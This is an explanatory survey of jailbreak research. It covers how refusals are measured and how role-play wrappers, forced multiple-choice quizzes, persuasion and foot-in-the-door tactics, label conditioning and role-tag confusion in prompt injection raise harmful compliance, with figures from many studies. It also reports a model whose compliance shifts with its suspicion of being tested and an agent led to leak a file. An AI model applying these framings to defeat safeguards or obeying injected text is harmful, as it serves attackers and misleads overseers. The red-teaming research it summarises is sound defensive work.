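# How prompt framing and trigger labels bypass refusals in safety-tuned language models

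## What is a refusal, and what counts as getting past one?

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to provide what the user asked for. Companies that build chat assistants train them to refuse requests for things such as malware or hateful posts. The training usually works, but a model that refuses a plain request will sometimes grant it when the prompt sets it in a story, puts a certain tag before the answer, or makes it look as if the model has already begun to answer. Researchers and users call an attempt to get past a refusal in this way a jailbreak.

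### How a model comes to refuse

During pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. That objective does not distinguish a chemistry lesson from a threat, so a model trained on both can write both. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) traces toxic and biased output to this web-scale data. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers clean the corpus with simple filters for particular web addresses or open profanity, which remove only a little of the harmful material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its developers also filtered out content that is not safe for work and scrubbed sensitive personal data, but left filters for individual harms to future work.

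Safety tuning comes after pretraining and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies, with reinforcement learning, in which each reply gets a score and the model learns to favor replies that score well. Beam's developers trained one copy of their model for safety this way, then merged what it had learned with the abilities of a second, general-purpose copy. The model keeps the abilities it learned in pretraining, and safety tuning covers a narrower range of text than pretraining did, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt pointed out in *Jailbroken* (2023).

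To hold a conversation, a model also needs input that shows who is speaking. The chat template provides this by joining the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence, with special tokens at the boundaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes special tokens as vocabulary entries reserved for structure, with no linguistic content. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) template, each turn opens with one such token, followed by the name of a role (system, user, model or tool). *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that other model families mark the same roles with entirely different tokens. After the user's last message, the template opens a turn for the model and the model predicts what comes next, so a chat reply is still the continuation of a document.

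### Framing, labels, triggers and prefill

Framing is the context around a request (a role, a scenario, a task, a format, earlier turns). It can change while the thing requested stays the same. Someone who wants a flatbread recipe can ask for it directly or ask for a scene in which a baker teaches it to an apprentice. If the scene contains the quantities and the steps, they get the same recipe either way.

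A label is a short marker of what kind of text follows or who is speaking. Examples are the heading "Weather report" above a paragraph and the role names in a chat template. A trigger can look like a label, but its effect comes from training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on examples in which every message that mentions a lighthouse gets an answer in French. "Lighthouse" is then a trigger, and nobody could guess its effect from the word alone.

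Prefill is text at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Much of its use is harmless. For example, the experiments in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) start the reply with a reasoning tag for maths problems and use no prefill for programming tasks.

The deliverable is what a fully cooperative answer would provide, such as a recipe, a set of instructions, a hateful post, or an explanation. A bypass keeps the deliverable and changes the context. The baker's scene keeps the deliverable if it includes the recipe. A request for the history of flatbread does not, because a model could grant it and still refuse to give the recipe. Wei and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a prompt P for something the model's developers trained it to avoid, submits a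 modified prompt P′, and succeeds only if the reply is on topic for P. If the reply to a question about bombs is a recipe for bath bombs, they put it in a third class called "unclear".

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) took 100 harmful requests that drew an explicit refusal when asked plainly and put each one, with its wording unchanged, inside nine published kinds of wrapper, including fiction, personas and the past tense. Some replies to the resulting 900 prompts explained how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. Such a reply does not count as a bypass, however long and fluent it is, because it does not provide what was requested.

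### Counting refusals and counting harm

The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the request, and the harmful compliance rate is the share that provide the harmful content requested. Jailbreak papers often report an "attack success rate", which may mean the harmful compliance rate or merely the share of replies that don't refuse. These two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model twice, first plainly and then inside a frame.

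| What the reply does | Asked plainly | Asked inside a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 90 | 45 |
| Evades (changes the subject, offers generalities) | 4 | 25 |
| Tries, but produces something useless | 2 | 12 |
| Delivers part of the harmful content | 2 | 8 |
| Delivers all of it | 2 | 10 |

Refusals fall by 45 points, from 90% to 45%, while harmful compliance rises by 14 points, from 4% to 18%, if partial answers count, and by 8 points if they don't. A tester who counted every non-refusal as harmful compliance would report a success rate of 55%, about three times the 18% found when partial answers count.

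Real replies show this gap between not refusing and complying. Of the 900 replies that Bin Safi collected from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the reference judge classified 52.0% as non-refusals and 16.9% as compliant. The gap was widest for the encoding wrapper, which disguises the request as a code or cipher. Of its 100 replies, 99 were non-refusals and none were compliant, partly because the classification scheme had no class for garbled attempts at decoding. Human annotators put compliance across the whole set at an estimated 27.1%, which narrows the gap but leaves it wide.

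A harmless reply can also be mistaken for a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four smaller models. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while another 51.5% either backed away because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Some of the apparent safety therefore came from the models' incompetence.

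Studies differ most in how they classify partial answers. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a widely used refusal benchmark, counts a reply as "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even if disclaimers surround it. It counts every other reply as a refusal, including a cheerful one that contains nothing useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses five levels and counts partial compliance and everything above it as harmful. A reply that one study labels an evasion can therefore be a refusal in another, so rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

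A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases that it flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is rare, as Mu (2026) found when comparing six automated judges in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. One test set held 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, and people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right on 85.5% of the replies, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 77.9%. The published percentages imply that the JailbreakBench judge missed 18 real jailbreaks and flagged 85 replies, 55 of them correctly and 30 as false alarms that inflate the attack's measured success rate. Its precision was 64.7%, its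 recall about 75% and its F1 69.6%.

### Detecting refusals by keyword and by model

The cheapest detector searches each reply for refusal cues (wording typical of a refusal) and ignores the rest. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases. Any reply that contains none of them counts as a jailbreak, except error messages and replies under ten characters. The method costs nothing and gives the same result every time, which matters when sorting about 215,000 replies.

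Searching replies for refusal phrases errs in both directions. A reply can contain such a phrase and still answer the question. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues searched for warnings about misuse as well as statements of inability. Their patterns flagged 50.0% of a sample of 200 replies as refusals, while human annotators flagged 35.0%. The requests came from students defending networks in a sanctioned competition, so these were cases of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A phrase is a more reliable sign of refusal when it opens the reply. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), an audit of 67 flagged replies found that all 54 that opened with the phrase were real refusals, while the four false alarms had it in the middle of a substantive answer. Under attack, however, a model may begin by declining and then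 provide what was asked, a case SORRY-Bench allows for.

Keyword lists also miss evasions and failures that use no stock phrase. In a check on 100 replies in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge agreed with human experts 62% of the time and had a false positive rate of 53.2%, mistaking more than half of the failed attacks for successes. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 92% of the time on the same replies, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. The gap is much smaller on plainly worded prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90.0% agreement with human consensus for string matching and 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier, on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal. A phrase list is a reasonable tool for an ordinary chat model under ordinary questioning, but a poor one for framed requests,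 where replies differ most from the stock wording.

The alternative is a model judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and picks a category. On SORRY-Bench's test set, keyword matching scored 37.3 for agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 78.9, and a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels scored 81.0 and took much less time than GPT-4o.

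Model judges also make mistakes, and framing makes some of them worse. One of Bin Safi's judges, Llama-3.1-8B, classed none of 900 replies from a Gemma model as compliant, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them because most were obvious refusals. It had put compliant answers mainly under "evasive", a class whose definition mentions fiction and disclaimers, so the fictional framing that got the target model to answer also led the judge to misclassify the answer. Larger judges largely avoided this. Other judges treat an answer as acceptable just because it includes a warning, a problem that *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) noted among its disagreements between people and model. A judge may also refuse to grade. The one in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) declined 34 of 800 items, which people then labelled.

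Judges make most of their errors in telling jailbreaks from off-topic replies. When *SpeechJBB* (2026) compared a GPT-4.1 judge with two human annotators, 360 comparisons produced 39 confusions between jailbreak and off-topic and two between refusal and jailbreak. This also helps explain why *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges do little better than chance on average. Its human labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. More structured judges do better on the harder cases that remain. JADES, the best of Mu's six judges, breaks the request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It was right on 92.3% of a dataset built by its own developers and 95.2% of one built by others.

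### Refusals across 16 models

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a taxonomy that separates what a reply does from how it is worded. The first layer records whether the reply delivers the requested output fully, partly or not at all. For replies that deliver nothing, two further layers record the reason given and the manner. They tested 12 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, making 16 configurations. Each received 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories, 132 from SORRY-Bench and 68 from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 classified the replies, and its first-layer labels matched human verdicts in 95 of 100 test cases.

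Overall, the models complied 21% of the time (17% fully and 4% partly). In 77% of cases they replied without complying, and in 2% the provider's filter blocked the exchange. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode.

| Model (200 prompts each) | Full | Partial | None | Blocked or uncoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 3 | 183 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 15 | 9 | 175 | 1 |
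| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 3 | 171 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 7 | 157 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 7 | 110 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 65 | 11 | 123 | 1 |

The 21% covers both requests for specialised advice, which models declined only 47% of the time, and requests about violent crimes, which they declined 95% of the time, so it is not a rate of dangerous answers. It also doesn't measure bypasses, because the prompts are the plain versions from SORRY-Bench, without added framing.

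Phrase lists that detect refusals by looking for apologies are out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. Most refusals still include an explicit statement that the model won't do the task, but in 22 to 34% of the Qwen models' refusals the reader had to infer this. In 39% of refusals, the model also offered a substantive alternative, an approach known as safe completion, so a long and helpful reply may still be a refusal.

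### Guard models and synthetic moderation data

Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard that marks prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. Researchers also use guard models as judges, but their judgments can differ. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the attack success rates for two of the tested models were about 30% apart depending on whether Qwen3Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the judge. Training a guard model takes many examples of harmful text, and developers often have another language model, the generator, write them. A safety-tuned generator will refuse some of these requests, and its refusals can end up in the dataset labelled "harmful". The classifier may then learn a shortcut, which is a feature, such as an apology, that predicts the category in the training data but isn't what the category means.

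## Which kinds of framing change a model's answer, and by how much?

A typical jailbreak prompt combines several framings, so its success rate doesn't show which one mattered. This table sorts framings by what they alter, and the user wants the same flatbread recipe each time.

| What changes | How the request might look |
|---|---|
| The speaker's role | The model answers as a village baker |
| The scenario | The request comes up in a scene set in a bakery |
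| The task and output rules | The reply must be a numbered training sheet with quantities |
| The permitted answers | The model must pick the best of four recipes |
| Social pressure | The user mentions that a famous chef is asking |
| Earlier turns | The model has already given a simpler recipe |
| The apparent purpose | The model takes the request for a test of its baking knowledge |

Researchers measured all of these in 2026, though with different requests and different definitions of success.

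### Role, scenario and task instructions

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, analyzed the components of role-play prompts. They wrote four wrappers, each of which gives the model a professional role, a situation and instructions for a report, and inserted harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. They tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4% of the plain requests and 0 to 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the wrappers.

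The plain prompts came with a short system message and the wrapped prompts had none, so for Llama and the two Qwen models the fall in refusals reflects both the wrapper and the missing message. Only the wrapper changed for Gemma, whose chat template has no system role, and its refusals still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench. The 52.7% comes from a phrase-matching rule that probably missed many of Gemma's refusals. When a model judge labelled a separate run on about half of the same requests, Gemma's refusal rate on plain prompts was 98.8%. If the rule did miss many refusals, the true fall was larger than the reported one.

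A second experiment kept the system message fixed and measured harmful compliance as well as refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona (the role and assignment before the request), a scenario (the text that presents the request as part of a situation) and task instructions (what to produce, under what rules and in what format). They then tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

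| Parts included | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Task instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and task instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and task instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

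Used alone, the wrapper's three parts raise the rate of harmful compliance by only 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points over a plain request. Any two parts together bring the rate above 50%. The full wrapper brings it to 80.2%, compared with about 35% if the separate effects simply added up.

With Qwen3 included, adding a scenario to task instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding task instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7. The size of the interaction is the difference between what the scenario adds when task instructions are present and what it adds when they are absent:

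(scenario and task − task alone) − (scenario alone − plain request) = 35.0 points

A scenario added only about 3 points to a plain request, but about 38 to one that already had task instructions. Adding a persona to the other two parts raised the total by another 12.4 points. With a persona present, the interaction was −9.2, probably because two parts already had such a large effect that the third could add less.

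The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, so Chowdhury and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which every uncertain or "other" label is wrong in the least favorable direction. The two large additions would still have positive effects, of 9.9 and 17.9 points, but the persona effect and the interaction could change sign. The errors are unlikely to all lean one way, but the finding that scenarios and task instructions matter is still better supported than the exact account of how they combine.

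Two pairs in the table, persona with scenario and scenario with task instructions, have nearly the same refusal rate (23.6% and 23.7%), but their harmful compliance differs by 15 percentage points. The pair without task instructions gets more replies that are neither refusals nor harmful.

Each harmful request also had a harmless twin with the same topic and form. The wrappers removed refusals of these twins too. Gemma refused 18.1% of the harmless AdvBench twins when asked plainly and less than 1% inside any wrapper, which suggests that the wrappers make models less inclined to refuse any request, harmful or not. In a later test, Llama received harmless requests with the scenario and task instructions of one wrapper. The judge classed 31.4% of the replies as harmful and found only 14.3% useful. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be judging error. But the wrappers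 are themselves about threats and attacks, so some of the harmful content may come from the wrapper rather than the request.

Larger models seem to resist the wrappers better. Under one wrapper, Llama-3.1-70B still refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests, though its harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, while the 8B model refused only 8.5%. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before it answered helped much less. It lowered harmful compliance on wrapped AdvBench requests from 97.4% to 91.1% and brought no improvement on HarmBench. Automatically generated role-play prompts, with three tries per request, also moved 46 to 62% of 50 requests from refusal to harmful compliance, so the effect does not depend on four particular texts.

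### Multiple choice with no way to refuse

Task instructions can also limit which answers are allowed. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models on these questions in seven formats. The first format is an open question. The next four make the choice increasingly explicit, and the fifth format asks the model to pick an option and explain why. The sixth and seventh also ask for a procedure.

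An attack counted as successful if the reply substantively chose or defended a harmful option. Replies that gave only the option's letter did not count. A stricter measure required usable steps or information that would make the harmful act substantially easier. By that measure, the average success rate rose from 5.0% in the open format to 51.7% in the pick-and-explain format for the English questions, and from 4.7% to 53.4% for the Chinese questions.

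Most of the quiz format's effect depends on having harmful answers in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but replaced the four options with harmless ones, four models still chose options, but their rates of severe answers fell from 26.7–71.0% to 0–2.0%. Removing the options and keeping the request for an explanation cut GPT-4o's success rate on the Chinese questions from 31.0% to 8.7%, while removing the request for an explanation barely changed it.

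Changing the format may also have changed the task, since choosing among four methods requires less of the model than writing one out. When the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, many models went back to refusing. On the Chinese questions, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0% and Qwen3-Max's from 65.7% to 20.3%. Part of the rise may therefore come from asking for less, but not all of it, because about half of the pick-and-explain replies contained severe content.

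Questions written by other models produced far higher rates. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 5.7% of the hand-written Chinese questions, but with 56.3% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.7% of those by Qwen3-Max and 99.7% of those by GPT-5. These figures use only the looser measure, and the generated questions may be closer to the border between harmful and harmless, so a rate near 100% doesn't mean that nearly every reply was dangerous.

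The simplest remedy is a fifth option that declines to answer. On the English pick-and-explain questions it had this effect:

| Model | Success rate with four harmful options (%) | With a refusal option added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |

Adding an option to refuse was nearly enough to get five of the six models to refuse. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, chose that option only 2.0% of the time. A system message about safety worked as well as the added option for GPT-4o, the only model on which Chen and colleagues tried it.

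Chen and colleagues had to fine-tune Llama, using 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 ordinary quiz questions in the same format. The attack's success rate on 60 new harmful questions then fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. An earlier attempt without the ordinary questions had taught it to refuse quizzes in general. The test was small and covered one model, but it shows that a model can easily learn to refuse a format instead of a kind of content.

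### Social pressure

Companies train models to be agreeable, and a persuasive prompt may exploit that. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of influence from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Every request was for help making a regulated drug or chemical. Each principle had a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. With six substances and 500 conversations for each combination of model, prompt and substance, there were 126,000 conversations in total.

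Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the prompt adds | Control (%) | With persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model has already granted | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | A family tie or other shared identity | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | The suggestion that others commonly do this | 57 | 76 |
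| Authority | A respected expert as the person asking | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | A sign that time is running out | 54 | 63 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favor the user has done | 24 | 31 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so the 35.3% compliance rate doesn't show how often these models help people make drugs in general. The ranking of the principles is also unreliable, because each effect depends on how the prompt words the principle.

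The control column may be the most informative part of the table. Compliance with the seven controls ranged from 19% to 57%, even though they all concerned the same substances, went to the same models, and left out the principle under test. This 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle. The controls differed in setting and format (one was written as a request to a piece of software), which again suggests that scenario and task can matter more than pressure on the model.

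Reasoning gave only partial protection. The models sometimes identified the user's attempt at flattery in their reasoning. An earlier study by the same group found a larger rise, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but it tested GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, and included an easier request, to insult the user. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

### Earlier turns

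Commitment had the largest effect. Unlike the other six principles, it works through an earlier turn of the conversation, in which the model grants a small request before receiving a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In the opposite, the door-in-the-face technique, someone asks for too much, gets refused and then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment with people, this second technique raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%.

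*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested this technique on nine commercial models. Each of the 60 test items ended by asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which one most deserves a certain criticism. The larger request, made first, asked the model to rank every institution in the class, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. None of these requests is dangerous, so the results concern reluctance to give opinions more than compliance with harmful requests.

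| Model | Asked directly (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After a refused larger request (%) | Change from asking directly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
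| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The changes are statistically significant for seven models but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Four Anthropic models became more willing to answer, while a fifth, Haiku 4.5, became less willing, as did the strongest OpenAI and Google models in the test. Jordan kept only items that Opus 5 sometimes refused, but this selection does not seem to explain Opus 5's large gain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the direct requests almost as often and became less willing on the same items.

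The third column controls for the effect of having any earlier exchange. Asking a neutral factual question on the same topic first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Using this condition as the baseline would have greatly overstated the technique's effectiveness and changed the conclusion for five models.

Another control replaced the larger request with one on an unrelated topic, which the model also refused. Refusing the unrelated request raised compliance by 16.8 points in Opus 5 and 10.7 in Opus 4.5, but significantly lowered it in five other models. In every model, compliance was higher after a refused request on the same topic than after an unrelated one, though the difference was sometimes tiny. Starting with a larger version of the same request therefore seems to increase compliance in every model, but whether this outweighs the effect of having just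 refused depends on the model.

None of this carried over to ordinary refusals. When Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused, no model gained significantly and Opus 5 lost 13.3 points. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Rewriting them as requests for explanations removed nearly all the refusals, but that changes what the model is asked to produce, not just the framing.

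### What the model thinks is being tested

A model that reasons before answering sometimes writes that the user may be testing it. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that compliance with harmful prompts varied with the kind of test the model described. They sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they made the model mention testing especially often. The model complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning described a test of capability, such as following instructions, but 25.2% of the time when it described a test of safety, such as whether it would refuse. This 32-point gap widened to 46 points when the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it more aware of being tested, and narrowed to 24 when they made it less aware.

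That is only a correlation, since the model may have refused a prompt that looks like a safety test anyway. To test for cause, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the remark described a test of following complex instructions, 70.7% when it described a test of the model's ability to refuse, and 58.7% when it mentioned testing without a particular purpose.

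The model refused 42.3% of the time in its original replies, which had no remark inserted, and more often with every inserted remark. The results therefore don't show that calling something a capability test gets past refusals. Remarks about capability raised refusals less than remarks about safety did. One capability remark, about whether the model could generate such content, led to slightly more refusals than the general remark. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same broad pattern. The remarks were in the models' own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user claims to be running a test.

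### Which effects recur across models

Among open models, the evidence for a general effect is strongest for role-play. The full wrapper raised harmful compliance in all four smaller models on both benchmarks, to at least 67.9% each time, and one wrapper had a weaker effect on Llama-3.1-70B. Forced multiple choice also worked on models from many developers, but the effect varied so much that an average is a poor guide to any one model. On the hand-written English questions, the highest success rate in any format was 4.3% for GPT-5 and 99.7% for Qwen3-8B.

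The two studies of conversation share three models: Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three became more willing to help with drug synthesis after granting an easier request. After refusing a larger request for an opinion, Haiku became less willing and the other two did not change significantly. The requests are too different for a direct comparison, but the results fit the view that building up from a small request works across developers, while backing down from a large one helps only with certain Anthropic models.

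The remaining results come from fewer models. The capability-test gap was observed in two open models of similar size, and the failure of the refusal option in one small Llama model. The role-play and multiple-choice experiments did not include Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, so the large effects seen in older and smaller models may not hold for the newer ones.

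## What do labels, role tags and trained triggers do?

Short markers can change what a model writes for different reasons. A heading such as "Weather report" works because the model's training text included many weather reports under similar headings. The role tags in a chat template work because the model was trained on conversations that use them, and a trigger such as "lighthouse" works because someone deliberately trained the model to respond to it. Anyone can type a heading, but the chat service normally controls the role tags, and perhaps only the developer knows the trigger.

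### Conditioning on a label

A language model estimates p(text | prompt), the probability of a continuation given the prompt. If its training documents have labels, it learns p(text | prompt, label). How much a label shifts the prediction depends on how much the label reveals about the text that follows.

Suppose 2% of the documents in a corpus of 10,000 are unsafe. An automatic tagger catches 90% of the unsafe documents and wrongly tags 1% of the safe ones.

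| | Tagged | Untagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe documents | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe documents | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Share unsafe | 64.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

More than a third of the tagged documents are harmless, but a tagged document is still about 300 times as likely to be unsafe as an untagged one. A model that has learned to predict this corpus will therefore produce unsafe text far more often with the tag than without it. With a worse tagger that wrongly tagged 5% of safe documents, only 26.9% of tagged documents would be unsafe, while 0.2% of untagged documents would still be unsafe. Adding the tag would then produce unsafe text less reliably, but leaving it out would avoid unsafe text about as well as before.

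Usually nobody supplies the label, and the model has to infer it from the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this as a weighted average over the possible labels:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, label) × p(label | context)

In the example, 2.78% of documents have the tag, and the average chance of unsafe text is 2%. If a prompt resembles tagged text closely enough to raise the probability of the tag to 50%, and nothing else changes, the chance of unsafe text rises to about 32%, even though nobody typed the tag. As Castillo and colleagues point out, whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate of the label. They trained a model that receives its labels through a separate channel, which the text cannot alter.

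### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each document with its web domain name, placed above the text, for the first 90% of training. They left the label out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one. They then had the model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored their toxicity with an automatic classifier. Starting each text with Wikipedia's address cut toxic output several-fold.

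The address also lowered toxicity, though by less, in a model trained on the same documents without the added addresses. That model had presumably learned what Wikipedia text is like from mentions of its name in ordinary text. Neither model had any safety tuning, and the test contained no harmful requests, so the results don't show whether an address can strengthen or weaken a refusal.

Web addresses also affected accuracy. The model trained with them answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of an imageboard known for offensive posts. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the model improved just as much over standard training, averaging 56.7 on ten tasks compared with 55.7. A label can therefore help a model sort its training data even if the label means nothing to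 people.

Developers also use this technique in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model whose pretraining examples each began with a readable line giving its content type, language, domain and source.

### Role tags and writing style

The role tags in a chat template also show how much authority a piece of text has. Developers train models to follow the system message and the user, and to treat text from a tool, such as a web page, as information only. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker disguises text from a less trusted source as an instruction from a more trusted one.

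In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags determine how a model internally represents the speaker. They wrapped ordinary web passages in each of five role tags in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the differences that the tags made.

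Next they applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in which the model, gpt-oss-20b, had reasoned before answering. The style of the reasoning passages affected the probe's output more than the tags did. With the correct tags, the probe gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That probability was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. In the last case, the probability of "user" was only 2%.

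The result held for other roles and models. Across 200 real conversations and four open models, user-written text still registered as 76 to 88% "user" when the researchers put it inside tool tags, and the "tool" reading never rose above 20%.

The probe's readings also predicted behavior. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to leak a file. It obeyed 2% of the time when the instruction registered as least user-like and 70% when it registered as most user-like. In a separate test with harmful requests, Ye and colleagues reworded text that imitated the model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style. The average "reasoning" reading fell from 79% to 29%, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style affects the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the tags leave no trace, because the probe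 detects only one simple pattern in the activations and the model may record the tag in some other way.

### The same claim in a different role

Role tags can have large effects when the style of the text does not conflict with them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* tested this by planting a wrong intermediate result in a model's own reasoning and asking the model to check its work. In some trials, the researchers also repeated the wrong claim, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

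The experiments covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of them, at least one outside role significantly increased explicit correction, and the best role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the model already caught most errors when just asked to check. A further experiment, with Qwen2.5-72B on math problems, separated the effect of marking off the claim from the effect of its role.

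| How the repeated claim appears | Explicit correction (%) |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7 |
| In square brackets | 33.3 |
| After a short prefix | 36.7 |
| Inside tags that name no role | 40.0 |
| As an entry in the system's memory | 70.0 |

Marking the claim off added up to 23.3 points, and presenting it as system memory added another 30.0. Some of those 30 points came from the ordinary meaning of the word "memory", because a nonsense word in its place worked less well. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added 6.7 points, which was not significant. The gains were in pointing out the error. Final answers barely improved, because models often recalculated silently and reached the right answer either way.

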